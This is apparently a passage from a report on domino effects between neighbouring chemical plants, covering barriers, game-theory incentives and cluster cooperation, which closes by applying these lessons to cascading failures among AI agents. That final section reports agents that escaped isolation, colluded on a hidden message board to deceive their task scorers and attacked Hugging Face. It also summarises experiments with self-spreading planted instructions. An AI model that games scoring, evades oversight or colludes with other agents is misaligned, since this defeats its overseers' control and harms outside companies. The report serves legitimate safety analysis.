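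Foam roughly doubled the time before the atmospheric tanks failed, but it saved hardly any of them because nobody could use the extra minutes. The crew made tanks further from the fire less likely to fail, but those closest to it still had up to a 90 per cent chance of failing.

The last row is optimistic. It requires a crew stationed in the cluster with water and equipment at hand, and the 5 minutes it allows are what Landucci and colleagues allow for the alarm alone. Ovidi and colleagues also assume that the crew's arrival stops the spread everywhere in the cluster. They expect municipal crews, who might need 30 to 60 minutes, to achieve about the same as no crew. They report no new fires after the fifth minute, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the crew fails in one case out of ten.

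Valente and colleagues used a program to search for the best set of barriers for six closely spaced tanks within a fixed budget. Without protection, almost every primary fire that could spread did so. The best set was fireproofing for all five atmospheric tanks and water sprinklers for one of them, which reduced the probability of spread to between 12 and 33 per cent, depending on the pair of tanks.

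That is a large improvement, but much smaller than one would expect from 70 extra minutes. On the probit above, a 31 per cent probability corresponds to a tank that lasts only 13 minutes, whereas a tank with 70 extra minutes would fail about once in 10,000 fires. Valente and colleagues seem to assume either a weaker effect for their 10 mm coating or a different damage curve. An engineer choosing a coating would need its tested performance, since the published studies disagree so widely about how much fireproofing helps.

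### Barriers that cross the fence

Neighbouring companies sometimes share fire-water mains, alarms and fire crews. A joint brigade inside a chemical park can reach a tank long before the public fire brigade. Inspectors at the 2009 workshop said a first response within 5 minutes was important for limiting the consequences until outside help arrives, and some wanted joint fire brigades. Some countries require the companies in a park to have a joint emergency organisation, at least where the hazards justify it.

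A shared water main has to be large enough for a fire involving several companies. Cozzani and colleagues calculate that cooling their 407-cubic-metre tank takes about 600 cubic metres of water an hour, including a safety factor of 3. A main that delivers 1,500 cubic metres an hour could protect two such tanks but not three. If each company calculated its needs separately, they might not notice the shortfall until several crews opened their hydrants at once. The pipe-rack fire at Priolo exhausted the water line.

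Safety barriers can also fail because ownership is divided. Many parks began as one company's site and later passed to several owners, along with the pipes and pumps. The most common gap Larsen and colleagues report in shared safety services is unclear responsibility for running and maintaining the common installations. In most of the countries they surveyed, the law does not require a Seveso operator to sign a contract with the park's operator about emergency tasks. If two companies each expect the other to test a pump, its probability of failure on demand may well be higher than any in the published tables.

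An active barrier can also have its parts on different sites. If a depot's detector senses a fire but the signal goes only to the depot's control room, the deluge on the neighbour's tank may not start until somebody telephones. Connecting the two alarm systems would remove that delay at little cost. The inspectors' checklist includes relevant questions about whether there is a shared alarm, who is responsible for it, and who tells the neighbouring sites about an emergency.

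A company can install barriers only on its own site. Fireproofing and deluge systems protect the tank that carries them, so a company can fit them to its own tanks without asking anyone. A foam system or bund at the depot also protects the neighbour's tanks, but only the depot's operator can install it.

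## Why might neighbouring companies underinvest in prevention, and what makes them cooperate?

A company that coats its tanks to protect them from a fire next door benefits from its own spending. But much of the benefit of a foam system on a depot's petrol tank may go to the neighbour, so the depot has less reason to buy one.

In an invented example, a foam system would cost a depot €50,000 a year and reduce expected fire losses by €30,000 a year at the depot and €40,000 at the neighbouring site. The two companies together would gain €20,000 a year, but the depot would lose €20,000, so it does not buy the system. The neighbour instead coats its tanks for €35,000 a year and avoids its €40,000 expected loss. Each decision makes financial sense for the company making it, but the companies together gain only €5,000 a year instead of €20,000, and the depot's tanks are no safer.

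A coating can also benefit other companies. In a row of three sites, a coated tank on the middle site that survives a fire at the first site cannot pass the fire on to the third. The tank's owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit either.

### A game between two neighbours

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) use game theory in *Interdependent Security* to study whether companies protect themselves enough when their risks depend on each other. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but not the bags that arrive from other airlines. They apply similar reasoning to computer networks and to fires in blocks of flats.

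In the simplest version, two identical companies each decide whether to invest. Investing prevents every accident that would start on the company's own site, but none that arrive from next door. Suppose that an accident costs a company 1,000. Without investment, it has a 20 per cent chance of an accident of its own. A neighbour that has not invested adds a 10 per cent chance of an imported one. Investing costs 190. (Kunreuther and Heal use 185 in their example, with the other figures the same.)

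- If both companies invest, each pays 190.
- If neither invests, each expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 from its own accidents. An imported accident adds a loss only if the company has not already had its own, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 80. The total is 280.
- If only one invests, it pays 190 and still expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from its neighbour's accidents, a total of 290. The other company bears only the 200 from its own.

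The table gives the expected cost to one company, depending on what both do.

| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests | 190 | 290 |
| Company does not invest | 200 | 280 |

A company saves 10 by investing if its neighbour invests, and by staying unprotected if its neighbour does not. Both investing and neither investing are therefore *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. Each company would be 90 better off if both invested than if neither did, but two companies that start without protection could remain that way indefinitely.

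The neighbour's decision matters because an accident can destroy a plant only once. If the neighbour is unprotected, there is a 10 per cent chance that the company will suffer the loss even if it invests in prevention. This reduces the value of the investment from 200 to 180, which is less than its cost.

At a cost of 190, a company should invest only if it thinks its neighbour is more likely than not to invest. At 185, a 25 per cent chance is enough. Below 180, the company should invest whatever its neighbour does.

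The problem changes if investing costs between 200 and 280. At 240, for example, both companies would still be better off if both invested than if neither did, since 240 is less than 280. But a company whose neighbour has invested can save 40 by not investing itself. This is *free-riding*, benefiting from a neighbour's spending without contributing. Both companies have this incentive, so neither invests. Kunreuther and Heal note that this case has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, whereas between 180 and 200 the companies have a coordination problem, which trust could solve.

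With more companies, investment by a few can sometimes make it worthwhile for the rest to invest. Suppose that six companies are all within reach of one another and that investing costs 150, with the other figures unchanged. A company with five unprotected neighbours has a 41 per cent chance of an imported accident, so investing saves it only 118, and no company would invest alone. If two companies invest, each of the others has three unprotected neighbours and would save 146, which is still less than the cost. If three invest, each of the others has two unprotected neighbours and would save 162, so it gains by investing too. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a more general treatment, studies the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest.

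### How well the game fits chemical sites

The coordination problem depends on the assumption that two accidents do no more damage than one. If an accident spreading from the neighbour could cost a company 1,000 on top of the loss from its own accident, investing would save the company 200 whatever the neighbour did. The assumption is reasonable for a small plant that one explosion would flatten, but less so for a refinery, where two fires could destroy different tanks.

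Real accident frequencies are also much lower than those in the example. Suppose the depot and the resin works each have an accident of their own once in 10,000 years, with a 5 per cent chance that it spreads to the other. If an accident costs either company €100 million, preventing its own accidents is worth €10,000 a year to each. An unprotected neighbour reduces that value by only five cents a year. The companies would have a coordination problem only if prevention cost each of them between €9,999.95 and €10,000 a year.

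Free-riding is a larger problem in this case, but still modest. Accidents at each site cost the other an average of €500 a year, so each company ignores about 5 per cent of the joint benefit when it decides how much to spend on prevention.

The incentives are much worse between unequal neighbours, such as the fire-prone warehouse and the gas store. Suppose the warehouse has a fire once every 1,000 years on average, at a cost to its owner of €2 million, and one fire in 20 spreads to the gas store and costs that company €100 million. Preventing the fires would be worth €2,000 a year to the warehouse and €5,000 to the gas store. If sprinklers cost €4,000 a year, the warehouse would not install them, although the two companies together would gain €3,000. The gas store could pay €3,000 a year towards the sprinklers, which would leave both companies better off, but it would first have to know about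 the hazard.

Coordination problems can still arise because some measures work only if both companies take part. A link between two alarm systems is useless if only one company connects to it. Even if the link is cheap, each company may sensibly wait until it is sure the other will connect.

### Models for chemical clusters

Genserik Reniers and co-authors have applied this kind of reasoning to chemical clusters since about 2009. In *A game-theoretical approach for reciprocal security-related prevention investment decisions*, Reniers and Soudan (2010) argue that neighbouring plants hesitate to pay for mutual protection against security risks because it brings them no direct return, and because a company that has invested fully can still suffer an accident that starts at a neighbour that has not. According to *An Economic Approach for Domino Effect Management*, a chapter of the 2022 book by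 Chen, Reniers and Yang, Reniers and Soudan also proposed a Multi-Plant Council to encourage companies in a cluster to cooperate.

In *A sequential-move game for enhancing safety and security cooperation within chemical clusters*, Pavlova and Reniers (2011) have this council move first by offering subsidies, and the companies then respond in their own interest. The council looks for the cheapest set of subsidies that leads every company to cooperate. Pavlova and Reniers classify the situation as a coordination game "with assurance", meaning that companies are willing to cooperate if they are confident that the others will.

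In the two-company game at a cost of 190, the council could achieve this by offering one company a subsidy of just over 10, which would persuade it to invest even if its neighbour did not. The neighbour would then invest without a subsidy, because 190 is less than 200. The council would spend about 10 to save the companies a total of 180.

*A game-theory based multi-plant collaboration model (MCM) for cross-plant prevention* (2012) focuses more on measuring the financial benefits of collaboration. Its model starts from the perceptions of the companies' prevention managers and combines information from the different plants to estimate these benefits for the whole area. An independent council would again run it. Reniers and Pavlova (2013) later described a domino game for an industrial park in which companies decide under uncertainty.

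These models are better developed as theory than as working tools. Pavlova and Reniers demonstrate their method on an illustrative example, and the abstract of the 2012 paper presents the council as a suggestion. Neither abstract mentions a trial by a company. A trial would be valuable because the models rely on information that companies might not report accurately. For instance, if the council subsidised only companies that needed help, a company could exaggerate its costs to qualify.

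*An N-Enterprise investment game under risk of domino accidents* (2020) models any number of companies choosing between high and low spending on safety. Companies that spend less benefit from the others' spending, and low spending becomes more attractive as the cluster grows. Higher losses from accidents make high spending more attractive. But low spending can also be a Pareto equilibrium, in which no company could do better without another doing worse. Uneven spending in a real cluster therefore does not prove there is a problem, because the best plan may be to spend heavily at a few critical sites.

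*Developing an external domino accident prevention framework*, by Reniers, Dullaert and colleagues, reports that most upper-tier companies in the Antwerp port area were willing to cooperate more intensively against accidents from outside their sites. This is consistent with an assurance game, where every company is willing to cooperate but waits for the others. However, a company can express willingness without committing to anything, so free-riders might well have given the same answer.

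### What parks and clusters do

Larsen and colleagues asked the authorities in 17 countries with industrial parks what they accept or require from companies in those parks. The answer "sometimes" covers differences between regions or types of site.

| Practice | Yes | Sometimes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority accepts one joint safety report | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Companies must have a joint emergency plan | 4 | 1 | 12 |
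| Companies must prepare a joint risk assessment | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Companies must analyse domino effects jointly | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Authority inspects the safety of the park as a whole | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Some of the "yes" answers referred to a law that had not yet taken effect. Joint safety reports were rare even where authorities accepted them. One country said they came mostly from sites that had recently split into two companies and from operators that shared a safety department. These companies were already used to working together.

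Very few industrial parks have a single body in charge. Of 282 parks, the survey identified only about nine where one owner ran all the establishments on behalf of the others. Some establishments did not accept that they belonged to a domino group.

These figures date from around 2009, but more recent Dutch evidence is similar. Van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues (2020) conducted 67 interviews and surveyed 11 inspectors for *Safety in (Petro)Chemical Clusters and Stand-Alone Companies*. They found that companies knew little about accident scenarios at neighbouring sites, even when the authorities had formally designated the companies as domino companies. The designated companies exchanged information mostly on paper and superficially. Each company worked out its own scenarios with little or no attention to hazards from adjacent sites.

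Companies that cooperated did so mostly on emergency response. They shared fire brigades, emergency plans, alarms and shelters, but rarely analysed risks, audited safety or planned maintenance together. This is consistent with their incentives. Sharing a fire brigade saves each company money and protects its own site, whereas a joint risk analysis requires a company to show its processes to a possible competitor, and much of the benefit may go to the neighbour.

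According to van Nunen and colleagues, the interviews also suggest that cooperation is harder in clusters that did not grow out of a single company, that cover a large area without a common fence, or whose members depend little on one another. Companies with very different processes may not see what they would gain, while companies with very similar ones may see each other as competitors. Sharing costs is difficult when some members benefit more than others. Some managers want to keep full control of their own sites, often because of pressure from a parent company.

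Bom found similar obstacles, including mistrust, confidentiality and the cost of collaboration, in the literature and in 12 interviews with managers. He also identified reasons to cooperate that have little to do with domino effects, such as cheaper safety training. Such savings may be a better starting point than accident prevention, because every company benefits within a year or two. Managers who already run a training programme together would also find it easier to discuss their accident scenarios.

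A Dutch project described in TU Delft's *Safety in Chemical Clusters* aims to develop a voluntary method for neighbouring companies to improve safety together, and a tool for tackling joint risks. The project could test the game-theory models, which have not been tested in practice. But a voluntary method will probably attract companies that already cooperate, so any evaluation should include clusters where companies don't cooperate.

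### Which remedies would change the companies' decisions?

The next table applies several remedies to the two-company game. If prevention costs 190, the companies will invest as long as each trusts the other to do so, but at 240 each would prefer to let the other pay.

| Remedy | Investing costs 190 | Investing costs 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable promise that the neighbour will invest | Enough | Not enough |
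| Subsidy | Just over 10 to one company | More than 40 to each, even if each trusts the other |
| Full liability for damage to the neighbour | Enough | Enough |
| Premium discounts from separate insurers | Not enough if the neighbour is unprotected | Not enough |
| One insurer for both, with a discount if both invest | Enough | Enough |
| Rule that both must invest | Enough | Enough |

The law requires companies in a domino group to exchange information, but this alone would not solve either problem. The companies in the game already know all the risks and costs, and they can still end up unprotected. Learning that its neighbour has not invested would even confirm a company's decision not to invest. Information is more useful for protecting a company's own site, because an engineer cannot choose a coating for a tank without knowing how much heat could reach it. It would also let the gas store's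 operator see that it should help pay for the warehouse's sprinklers.

**Liability.** According to Kunreuther and Heal, a company that had to pay for the damage its accidents did next door would invest in prevention whenever it cost less than 300, because it would count the neighbour's expected loss of 100 as well as its own 200. They warn that establishing the cause of the damage can be slow and expensive. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, investigators needed many months to find out which bag had carried the bomb and where it came from.

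The origin of a fire that crosses a fence is usually easier to establish, but responsibility may still be disputed, for example when two fires at different companies together destroy a tank that would have survived either one. The law may also not hold a company liable for damage to its neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York ruling that someone who negligently sets fire to a building is liable to its owner, but not to the owners of other buildings the fire reaches.

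A small company may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes to its neighbours. Swuste and colleagues put the cost of the 2011 fire at Chemie-Pack, a company in the Dutch port of Moerdijk, at €71 million. If a warehouse owner has assets of €5 million and no insurance, a possible claim for €100 million deters them little more than one for €5 million. Full compensation could also weaken the gas store's reasons to protect its own tanks. Courts could limit this effect by reducing compensation when the victim has neglected ordinary precautions.

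An ordinary insurance policy covers the policyholder's losses whoever caused them. If the companies have separate insurers and one company's neighbour is unprotected, that company's insurer can offer a discount of only 180 for investing in prevention, which costs 190. A single insurer for both could make the discount conditional on both investing. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a discount of 200 each, but the insurer could afford up to 280, because its expected payments would fall by that much per company.

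*Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies* (2008) concludes that deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, can partly correct underinvestment. So can "at-fault" insurance, which puts the cost on the party responsible. These results are theoretical. In practice, an insurer needs to understand both its customer's plant and the neighbouring ones, and a discount helps only if the people who decide on safety spending know about it. At Crosby, the insurer's flood warning apparently reached few of the staff.

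A rule that requires every company to invest in prevention can leave each of them better off, but it works only if it covers the companies that matter. Van Nunen and colleagues report that Dutch authorities cannot enforce measures against domino effects at companies just below the Seveso threshold. A company can also drop out of the Seveso regime by outsourcing some of its activities to a neighbouring company, even though this only moves the hazard to the neighbour's site.

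A fine for not investing changes a company's decision as much as a subsidy of the same size. The fine costs nothing if every company invests, whereas somebody has to fund the subsidy. Subsidies may also encourage companies to delay measures they would otherwise have paid for themselves. They make most sense where the company that must act gains little from it, as in the warehouse example. In that case, it would be fairer for the gas store to fund the subsidy than for taxpayers to.

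Van Nunen and colleagues recommend a body for the whole cluster to make sure every company knows its responsibilities. A neutral coordinator could also hold confidential data that competitors would not show each other, and work out how to share costs. The main disadvantages are slower decisions and some loss of independence for the members.

A coordinator without any power over its members could solve the problem if prevention costs 190, but not if it costs 240. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require its members to take certain precautions and let them refuse business from companies that do not. The owner of an industrial park could do something similar by writing safety requirements into its leases. Each new tenant would then know the others had accepted the same terms. This would be much harder in a park where the companies already own their land.

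Even a coordinator with strong powers might spend too little if it represented only the companies, because they would share the cost of extra protection while some of the benefit would go to nearby residents, who have no seat on the council. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar argument for building codes, since a collapsing building harms people other than its owner. Public authorities therefore need to set minimum standards even in a cluster where the companies cooperate well.

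## What does this experience suggest about cascades among interconnected AI systems?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a company database, and chooses its next step based on the result. Companies increasingly let their agents exchange work with other agents, including those of suppliers or customers, so an error in one agent can cause an error in another.

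Several works have compared AI with hazardous industries, though mostly not to study cascades. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques that AI developers could adopt from other safety-critical industries. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, from a process safety newsletter, compares badly aligned AI to refinery and chemical plant accidents that happened as side effects of production goals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to argue that designers should remove hazards where they can, which reduces the need to control them. *Looking Forward* (2025) comes closest to discussing domino effects. It describes "domino chain effects" in power grids and similar networks, and predicts that AI systems will become more vulnerable to cascading failures as they grow more complex.

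The closer comparison with neighbouring Seveso sites that follows is an inference from the industrial evidence, not an established method.

### How a failure could pass between AI systems

An escalation vector between AI systems is any link through which one system's output can change what another does. The most common is a message. If a supplier's agent reports the wrong delivery date, a customer's agent may reschedule a production line around it. A false note in a shared file can have the same effect days later, when another agent reads it.

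A failure can spread through shared tools, passwords and access keys without any message passing between agents. An agent that deletes records from a shared database harms every agent that relies on them. An agent that obtains another company's access key can act directly on that company's systems.

AI systems that share a model can fail from a common cause. Suppose ten insurers use agents built on the same language model, and the model misreads a clause in a standard contract. All ten agents make the same mistake, although they have never exchanged a message. Cutting the links between the agents would not help, but moving five insurers to a different model might protect them.

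*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) considers the reuse of one model across many applications particularly vulnerable to cascades, although a fault in the shared model would strictly be a common cause rather than a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the correlated errors that systems may make when they share models, data or instructions from the technical and institutional dependencies that can then transmit those errors. It also argues that anyone who claims a cascade is possible should specify the initiating action, the propagation mechanism and the barriers that would have to fail. An engineer would ask for much the same account of a domino effect.

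*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) claims that AI failures spread between layers, from hardware up to cooperating agents, whereas failures in many traditional kinds of engineering are more localised and predictable. That contrast is hard to accept for the chemical industry, given accidents such as San Juan Ixhuatepec. The clearer difference is that physics limits how far heat and blast can reach.

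### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models when some of the agents gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board on shared internal infrastructure, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five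 days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Several facts point to a common cause. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible as set, and those agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, although others took part. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) as much as of security. Agents had set up another, less important message board about five hours before the main one, so communication did not depend on one unusual agent.

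Other facts point to a chain. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours, and agents soon used it for joint projects to deceive the software that scored their tasks. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects and was apparently meant to find out how the scoring worked. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 runs METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments traceable to this agent, directly or through others.

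With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent. The estimate also leaves out agents that only responded to messages from others, so it probably understates how many agents the board influenced.

The incident therefore involved both a common cause and a chain. Many agents tried to cheat at the same time because they had impossible tasks and shared a model, and hundreds of them attacked the same company because of the message board. The accident at the TUPRAS refinery was similar, in that an earthquake started several fires and one of them later spread. If OpenAI had blocked the board, some agents would probably still have cheated on their own, but an attack on this scale would have been much less likely. Being more certain would require running the same tasks again with and without the links.

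The shared cause alone was not enough to involve most of the agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. Others may have had tasks they could complete, or may never have come across the board.

METR's figures are approximate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some communication was also missing from their data.

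Unlike a fire, the agents tried one route after another and shared what worked. A safeguard's failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how well it would hold against them, as it would be against a human attacker. For the same reason, 700 agents working together are more dangerous than 700 working separately.

### Experiments on how errors spread

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and others, classifies the risks that arise or get worse when advanced AI systems interact. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and discusses network effects as one of the factors behind them, so domino effects are only part of its subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks.

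Experiments have started to measure how easily errors spread between AI agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software frameworks for connecting agents by planting one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some set-ups that included a reviewer or quality checker.

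How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent infected the whole system. When the error was planted in an outer agent, the infection rate was only 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. The central agent is important in the same way as a tank with high betweenness.

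Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model. In each round, an agent that reads a message from an infected agent adopts the error with probability β, and an infected agent drops it with probability δ. A small outbreak grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the agents feed messages back to one another. If every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. For this kind of network, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With five agents, β × ρ is 4 × 0.37 = 1.48, about 60 times δ. The model would expect the one infected agent to become about two and a half after a single round.

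The condition can mislead when messages pass only forwards along a chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. But in the chain-like network that Xie and colleagues fitted, the error still reached 92 per cent coverage. Similarly, a fire that moves once along a row of tanks can destroy them all without meeting any such condition.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared a common cause with a chain more directly. They gave questions that required facts from several documents to teams of agents, testing six ways of organising a team and three language models. They put the same factual error either into the input that all the agents shared or into the input of a single agent. Averaged over the six kinds of team, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was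 in the shared input, and by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input.

The shared error therefore did at least four times as much damage. Xie and colleagues' finding that a single error could infect every agent need not contradict this, because the two experiments measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted a planted claim, which the other agents may have had little reason to doubt. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and the uninfected agents still had correct evidence. The number of agents that adopt an error therefore doesn't determine how many outcomes it changes or how important those outcomes are.

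Yu and colleagues also tried to predict a whole team's response from measurements of each agent, much as a cluster model combines the probabilities for separate tanks. Their predictions ranked conditions well, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 (1 is a perfect ranking). Across ten subject areas, the average correlation was 0.81, but the predicted size of the effect was sometimes far off. For now, such a model may be better at finding the weakest arrangement than at estimating how often it will fail.

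### Instructions that spread themselves

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied instructions that tell each agent to pass them on. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, then tested them in two settings. In one, six coding agents worked on a shared project, and one started with the instruction. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an instruction survived only if an agent had saved it in its own files.

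In the second setting, the infection rate for the best instructions to perform an action dropped slightly at the second meeting and then stayed roughly constant. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an instruction that passes on with probability *p* at each meeting will tend to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. Agents that saved the instruction in a file that loads whenever they start passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so two further meetings each would be enough for exponential spread. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on 17 per cent of the time and would need about six.

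The rate of spread depended heavily on the model. The instructions did not spread through Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly spread through Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful instructions generally spread less well than harmless ones. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions almost stopped the spread, even when the researchers searched for instructions that could overcome the warning.

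The spread also largely failed in a more realistic setting. On an imitation social network, the same search found no successful instruction, and only a version that relied partly on conventional malware had moderate success. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread instructions this way but no evidence that any was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contributed to the study, so an independent comparison of models would be useful. The study's code and transcripts are public.

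### What transfers from the process industry

The most useful lesson is probably the need for somebody to look at the connected systems together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government funded, describe failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. They distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents.
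- Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The first is like a single Seveso site and the second like a well-run chemical park. The third has no close industrial equivalent, since even unfriendly neighbours in a port are under the same authority.

An organisation that looked at all the systems would need one list of those that can change each other's data or actions, and another of those that depend on the same model, tool or supplier. The systems involved in the July incident would have appeared on both. A model provider could compile part of the second list from its customer records, but it would not know about agents on competitors' models and would have an interest in playing down faults in its own models.

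A central agent that checks the others' work is a smaller version of the same idea. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an earlier study in which errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. But experiments by Xie and colleagues show that an error in the central agent can reach all the others. The central agent therefore needs more protection than the agents it checks, like a control room that serves a whole chemical park.

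Exchanging hazard information also seems to be a practice that would work well for AI systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents also reached other outside systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Companies in a domino group at least know who their neighbours are and whom to contact.

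A third lesson is to count failures that start in other systems. Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent alone and finds one wrong order in 1,000. In use, the agent also receives messages from a supplier's agent. One message in 100 is false, and the purchasing agent acts on one false message in five. If each order depends on one message, this adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or two wrong orders in 1,000. The test was accurate for the agent alone, but the error rate in use is about three times as high.

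Safety barriers for interconnected AI systems also need to be independent of each other. If two monitoring programs use the same language model, they may both miss the same harmful message, just as two water sprays supplied by the same main both fail if the main does. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security in critical infrastructure, lists as an open question the conditions under which protective AI systems make a cascade worse.

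The incentives may also be similar. A company that restricts what its agents can do outside its own systems gives up convenience, while much of the benefit goes to other companies, as in the investment game between neighbouring sites.

Independent accident investigation should also transfer to AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes plans to strengthen oversight and centralise incident response. Those plans could reduce the risk OpenAI poses to others, but they do not replace an outside investigator or a list of connected systems at different companies.

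### What does not transfer

Physical distance offers little protection between AI systems. Each petrol tank in Khakzad's row has only one or two neighbours, while an agent on a network might contact hundreds of others. This is the main difference between the two cases, because the probability that fire passes to the next tank is the same at every step too. The nearest equivalent of distance is the number of other systems an agent can reach, which an operator can reduce by restricting the agent's accounts and connections.

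Damage thresholds are even harder to transfer. A steel tank responds to 15 kW/m² of heat in much the same way whether petrol or xylene is burning, but an agent's response to a false claim can depend on how the claim is worded. Xie and colleagues found that a bare false claim, inserted as a message, seldom corrupted the final result, but the same kind of claim presented as official policy succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts in five of the six frameworks. A threshold measured with the first wording would have been almost useless for predicting the effect of the second.

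Position in the network can be a weak predictor of the outcome. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how a change in one agent's values affected the rest of its group, and tested whether a simple formula based on the network's layout could predict the effect. The formula explained only 12 per cent of the variation. It worked moderately well when every agent was connected to every other, but in groups with a central agent its predictions tended to be in the wrong direction.

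An AI system has no true equivalent of fireproofing. The short warning in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues comes close, since it is always present and costs almost nothing. But it works only through the model's response to it, which an update could change, whereas the coating on a tank still works when the tank is refilled with a newer version of the same product.

A map of domino groups also relies on the sites staying where they are. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes agents that find and choose outside services while they work, so the chain of suppliers can differ each time. An authority might need to record what each agent is permitted to connect to, because a record of last month's connections could be out of date.

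AI systems also have some advantages over tanks. An operator can often stop a program and restore an earlier copy, although that cannot undo a payment or recover leaked data. Researchers can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times, whereas they have rarely tested full-size tanks to destruction. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates of how each one responds to errors. These estimates may apply less widely than failure probabilities for steel tanks, but they are much easier to update.

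### Is anyone required to identify connected systems?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. This duty is closer to an upper-tier operator's safety report than to Article 9 of the Seveso directive, which requires a public authority to look at a whole neighbourhood. A provider could include interactions with other companies' systems in its assessment, but it could not see most of those interactions.

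Despite this difference, an AI law or code somewhere may still require somebody to identify groups of interacting systems. Other countries have their own rules, and a general duty to manage risk might be broad enough to include the task. Reid and colleagues' framework is guidance and imposes no duties, but it identifies who could act on each risk and describes the gap where no existing organisation could. It makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether a regulator should fill those gaps.

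A regulator that wanted to copy Article 9 would first have to decide which AI systems belong in the same group. If any possible connection counted, almost every agent with internet access would be in one group, which would be useless for exchanging information. A more practical start would be to list systems that can change each other's data, spend each other's money or use each other's credentials without a person's approval. Users of a shared model may have no contact with one another, so the provider would need to tell them about a fault.
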